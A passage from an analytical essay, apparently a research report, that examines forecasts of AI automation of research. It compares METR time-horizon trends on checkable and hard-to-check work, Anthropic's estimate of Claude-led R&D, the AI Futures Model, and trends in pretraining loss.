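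Checking already seems to be slowing work down. The technology site The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In mathematics, The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three AI-written manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing a large collection of results, because a sign error had undermined an argument. OpenAI revised 14 others the same day.

METR's measure would also be slow to detect a failure of judgement, because the index mostly reflects checkable work. If the company's research had become faster but less original, scores on existing benchmarks could keep rising for some time before the lack of new ideas slowed their growth.

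### The share of work that Claude leads

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee it, and where the computing power goes. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

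To lead a task, Claude has to complete most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found out why a data pipeline had broken, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. This is substantial independent work, but a test can show whether the pipeline runs again. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a more consequential kind of leadership, in which AI decides which direction research should take, but the 26% is not evidence that Claude does this.

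The estimate weights tasks by human working time, and the hardest choices in research often take little time. If a team spends two hours choosing a project and 78 hours carrying it out, the choice makes up 2.5% of the time. By this measure, Claude could lead nearly all of the work without ever choosing a project. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months shows a large change in how Anthropic's staff work, but most of the rise could have come from checkable tasks.

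Claude also supplied some of the ratings. A model that rates its own part in a project may misjudge who made the important decisions, especially if they were made in a conversation it has no record of. The sharp rise could also partly reflect a change in how staff write requests, since an engineer who trusts Claude more will give it a broader prompt for the same job.

Staff surveys have their own problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey on model use provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Similar doubts apply to OpenAI's survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. This result suggests that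 researchers find agents very valuable, but it does not show which parts of their work they value them for.

Both companies decide what to measure and what to publish, and both have reasons to appear advanced to investors and careful to regulators. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations enough access to check its measurements. These evaluators could ask engineers to rate a random sample of projects without seeing Claude's ratings. They could also record separately who chose the question, who did the work and who decided that the result was good.

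## Extrapolating timelines from checkable work

If hard-to-check work lags behind checkable work, dates taken from METR's trend will be too early for many jobs. How much too early depends on whether the lag is a level gap, a rate gap or a ceiling. A full-time working month, about 167 hours, is a convenient milestone for comparing the three.

### The arithmetic

If a horizon grows at a steady rate, then:

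months until the milestone = doubling time × log₂(milestone × gap / 27 hours)

The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured on checkable tasks in November 2026 was 27 hours. For any kind of work, the gap is how many times shorter the horizon is than on checkable work, so it equals 1 for checkable work itself. A working month is 6.2 times as long as that 27-hour horizon, a difference of 2.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach a one-month horizon on checkable work in about 9.5 months, around September 2027.

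Now suppose the horizon on some hard-to-check work is 50 times shorter, or 32 minutes. METR found a gap of about this size for computer use in 2025, and Naam's ratios for research inside OpenAI and Google are a little smaller. If both horizons grow at the same rate, hard-to-check work reaches the milestone 5.6 doublings, or 20 months, later, in about May 2029. If the hard-to-check horizon also takes twice as long to double, reaching the milestone takes 60 months in all, until late 2031. If that horizon has a ceiling below 167 hours, it never reaches the milestone.

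METR's 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 2.1 to 4.9 months, which gives a range for each case:

| Months until a one-month horizon | Doubling every 2.1 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 4.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable work | 5.5 | 9.5 | 13 |
| 50 times shorter, same growth | 17 | 30 | 41 |
| 50 times shorter, doubling takes twice as long | 35 | 60 | 81 |
| Ceiling below 167 hours | Never | Never | Never |

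An error in the estimated gap changes the forecast less than an error in the estimated growth rate. If the gap were 100 instead of 50, the second case would take 3.6 months longer, while doubling the doubling time would add 30 months. Yet researchers have much better evidence about the size of the gap than about whether it is growing.

METR's naive extrapolation of the trend reaches 200 hours in July 2027. The formula gives early October, counting from the November report. The two dates would agree if the trend had already reached 27 hours in September. That is plausible, because METR plots each horizon at the model's release date, which comes before the test.

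The trend depends on which years and tasks are included. When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the one-month horizon would be 17, 11 and 8 months away. Replacing and adding some tasks had shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, or by about 20%. All of these tasks were checkable and most came from the same source, so a move to a different kind of work could easily change the rate more.

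The calculation also assumes that a 50% chance of success is good enough, which is less likely if a person has to find the failures. With a slope of 0.6, an 80% horizon of one month requires a 50% horizon of about 830 hours. The current trend for checkable work reaches that in 18 months, in May 2028. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that AI was unlikely to do one-month tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. The trend now gives a date only four or five months later. But Greenblatt also doubted that such a system would quickly lead to full automation of AI research, and a horizon on checkable tasks cannot show whether it would.

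### What the forecasting models assume

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a simulation by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. It predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones. The first, the Automated Coder, is reached when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simulation put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less in the meantime.

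In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project says its original simulation forecast the date of the Automated Coder by using METR's coding horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) the milestone would require. The coding forecast was therefore based on checkable work. Hard-to-check work enters the forecast at the later milestones, which depend on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and directions.

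Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates earlier. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

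Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. They then estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulated histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
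| Continuing the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much each point on a capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share some data and all extrapolate recent trends. They also depend on indirect evidence about judgement. In the median simulated history that matches the 1.7-fold speed-up, AI already matched the median researcher's research taste in September 2026. Yet in *TASTE*, even the best model was much worse than researchers at choosing between proposals.

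Both could be right, since *TASTE* tests quick choices between whole projects, and much of a researcher's taste goes into smaller decisions. But if faster coding and cheaper experiments caused the speed-up, the simulation could be overestimating AI's taste and placing AI too close to full automation. The predicted dates moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required the simulated speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, so the result depends on how they fit the model to the evidence.

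METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, made by one of METR's researchers, that estimates the time until near-full automation of AI research. Hard-to-check work probably makes up much of what would still be left to people. If people keep 10% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research can go at most 10 times as fast, compared with 100 times if they keep 1%. A trend in coding horizons gives little information about how much of the work people will keep.

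In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra made a forecast without a simulation. Cotra's median prediction for the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this prediction much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

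METR's November result of 27 hours is closer to the January prediction. At the current rate, it would grow to about 35 hours by the end of December. The comparison is rough, because Cotra's guess was for software tasks like those in METR's old collection, and the newer tasks may be harder for their length. It still shows the risk of revising a forecast after one noisy measurement, such as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

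Cotra's forecast accounts for hard-to-check work in two places, the first of which is how well tasks are specified. Cotra thought that agents already had horizons above 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, such as writing a C compiler. That is at least eight times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, which leave more for the agent to work out.

The second is the division of long projects into parts. One person has to debug a failing test because each step depends on the last, but a project that would take a year usually consists of many shorter tasks that different people can do. If AI agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, a managing agent might divide a project of any size among them, and time horizons would stop being a useful limit.

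Cotra doubts that this will fully work. Dividing a six-month project into parts that workers can finish without knowing the whole might itself take two months. A program can check each part, but a bad division may only become apparent when the parts fail to fit together. If AI started at the same level in such planning as in coding and improved as fast, it would reach a two-month planning horizon in about 13 months on METR's trend. If its planning horizon started 50 times shorter than its coding horizon but grew at the same rate, this would take about 33 months.

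### One curve or two

Anthropic and the philosopher Toby Ord disagree about whether hard-to-check skills follow the trend at all. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay on AI systems that develop their own successors, considers whether progress will stall and allows that more computing power and data may not produce the judgement of a great researcher. But Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, because every capability it can measure, including success on open-ended tasks, has so far followed "the same curve".

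Ord replies that tasks whose results are hard to check follow a different curve, which plateaus lower. In the terms of the earlier arithmetic, this plateau is a ceiling, whereas Anthropic expects at most a level gap.

Anthropic's evidence includes a rise from 26% to 76% in Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks in the six months to May 2026. A second Claude model judged success by whether the first had clearly done the task without needing corrections. One such task was to find out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude had to work out its own approach, but anyone could see whether the crashes stopped. Many of the tasks probably have results that are similarly easy to check, even though the method is left open.

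Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring research judgement. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work where a person had taken an unproductive direction, and asked models to suggest the next step. A judge model that knew how the session had ended compared each suggestion with the person's choice. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was rated better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. At 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better about 20% of the time.

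So judgement is improving, which is evidence against a ceiling at the level of late 2025. But it seems to be improving more slowly than coding. Over similar periods, the odds of success rose ninefold on the open-ended coding tasks and 1.7-fold on the choice of a next step. This only weakly supports Ord's view over Anthropic's, because the tests use different standards and scores on the second have a practical limit. Even someone who knew how the session ended could not suggest a better step every time.

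More data of the same kind may not settle the dispute soon. Suppose the horizon for hard-to-check tasks starts at 32 minutes, doubles every 3.6 months at first, and then follows the simplest S-shaped curve to a ceiling of 40 hours. After a year it would be 4.9 hours, compared with 5.4 hours under steady exponential growth, a difference too small for current methods to detect. After two years, the figures would be 23 and 55 hours. Both sides should therefore expect what Anthropic has observed at this stage, that the curve has not yet bent.

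The starting point can also mislead in the other direction. Nguyen and Fithian found that software tasks get barely harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. If the same is true of hard-to-check work, a horizon could rise quickly from a few minutes to half an hour and then grow more slowly, even if there is no ceiling.

### If reinforcement learning drives the growth

Whether growth lasts and how widely it spreads also depend on its cause. Developers have expanded reinforcement learning very quickly since 2024, partly because it started small. If a company spends 100 units of computing power on pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and 1 unit on reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9%. A second tenfold increase raises it by 82%, and a third by 450%. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share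 of the total, it can grow only about as fast as the company's total supply of computing power.

If each tenfold increase brings a similar gain, progress should slow at that point. If the doubling time returned to METR's original seven months, the one-month horizon would be 18 months away for checkable work and 58 months away for work with a 50-fold level gap. A general slowdown can therefore delay hard-to-check work about as much as a rate gap would.

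The horizons show no clear slowdown yet. METR's doubling time since 2024 is 89 days (just under three months), somewhat shorter than the November 2026 figure of 3.6 months. But the later estimate's uncertainty interval includes both figures, and the tasks have changed. Developers can also make reinforcement learning more efficient, so the rate of progress can change even if the share of computing power stays fixed.

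Saturation matters for the forecasts based on METR's assessment of Anthropic. In a comment added to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Each company's models sped up once, by about the same factor, but Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup could therefore come from adopting the same training methods later, and AI assistance could have contributed much less than METR guessed.

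This explanation and METR's lead to different predictions. If a single change in training caused the acceleration, Anthropic's models should improve at a new but constant rate. If AI assistance caused it, the rate should keep rising as the models get better. The index scores so far cover only about a year and are too noisy to show which prediction is right.

Doubts about what caused the recent speed-up weaken the case for rapid automation but do not remove it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), a comment on the same assessment, divides the process by which AI improves AI into three stages: better models supply more research labour, labour adds to the total research effort, and research effort produces better models. If AI labour did not cause the speed-up, a given amount of research effort must be producing more progress than before. This strengthens the third stage, although the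 effect might not last if it came from a one-time gain from reinforcement learning.

### If pretraining drives the growth

Pretraining could spread gains more widely, because it needs no verifier. The correct next word is already in the text, whether that text is a program, a legal brief or a novel. Developers measure how well a model predicts unseen text by its loss:

pretraining loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

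OpenAI has published this loss, also called log-perplexity, for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to use the loss as a shared measure for safety standards, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. In that fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability the model gives to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and by 17% a year at the later one.

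If the faster decline in loss continued and made models better at everything people write about, hard-to-check work could catch up or at least keep pace. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the result does not show that models have improved as much at predicting medical notes or research proposals. Code may have benefited most, since AI companies have strong reasons to improve models' coding. Measuring the same models' loss on text from many fields could test this.

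Loss is also only loosely related to ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning.

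The 2026 data show the reverse. Loss broke its trend, but Epoch AI's capability index and a second index called MCI did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, to explain this, METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long outputs, such as chains of reasoning. Faster progress in prediction has not yet produced an equally sharp break in measured ability, even on the mostly checkable tasks in such indexes.

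The faster decline may also be temporary. According to *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years before it solved the problem around March 2026. It could then apply two years of accumulated research and a large supply of unused computing power within a few months. If so, extending the new slope would mistake a period of catching up for a permanent rate. gw calls this the null hypothesis and does not claim to have proved it. Lorica reports that Pachocki, by contrast, expects that AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

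Even if the decline continues, improving prediction mainly makes a model better at producing what people would have written. That could bring its legal briefs closer to an expert's standard, but it would help less with exceeding that standard, or in fields where experts' own judgement is poor.

### Whether the last skill sets the date

Forecasters who expect early automation of AI research often argue that this research is unusually easy to check. Anthropic notes that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, Claude has to make the code that trains a small model run faster while still passing correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled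 researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the strong model's results under weak supervision and its results when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and made the work checkable by turning a broad question into a score. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so a high score did not guarantee what people ultimately wanted.

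The opposing argument is that a job isn't fully automated until AI can do its hardest part:

date of full automation = the latest date among the skills that the job requires

With the dates in the first table, AI would take 30 or 60 months to become able to do a job that needs both checkable coding and hard-to-check planning, however good it became at coding in the meantime. Uncertainty about many skills also adds up. If a job needs ten skills, and each has an independent 90% chance of being ready by some date, the chance that all ten will be ready by then is only 35%. If the skills always improved together, it would stay at 90%. The dispute between Anthropic and Ord is partly about which assumption is closer to the truth.

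How far this argument applies depends on the milestone. The Superhuman AI Researcher only has to be worth more to a company than a human team working without AI. Thousands of fast agents could meet that standard with mediocre research taste, by testing many ideas that a human team would have to choose between. AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks can't make up for a missing skill in this way. A ceiling on hard-to-check work would therefore weaken Lifland and colleagues' forecast for this second milestone, a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, much more than their forecast for the first.

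Automating the checkable part of AI research first could also help AI acquire the last skill sooner. Davidson estimates that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even without further acceleration. Suppose that automating only the checkable part, after 9.5 months, doubled the speed of progress on everything else. The remaining 50 months in the rate-gap case would shrink to 25, and AI would reach the one-month horizon on hard-to-check work after about 35 months instead of 60. If there were a ceiling, faster research would not help unless it led to a training method that removed the ceiling.

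Computing power might limit such a speed-up, because testing many directions instead of choosing well takes many more experiments. Davidson considers the roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic strong evidence against the view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra computing power. A shortage could still appear later, and some improvements may only show up in very large models, so researchers would not find them in small experiments.

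The other limit is how long outcomes take to appear. Anthropic points out that more intelligence cannot reveal early what a drug does over decades of use. An AI company can shorten the wait for a training run, but a model that had to learn long-term medical judgement from outcomes would still need to wait for them. When AI will be able to do such work therefore depends on whether judgement learned from fast feedback carries over to decisions where feedback is slow.
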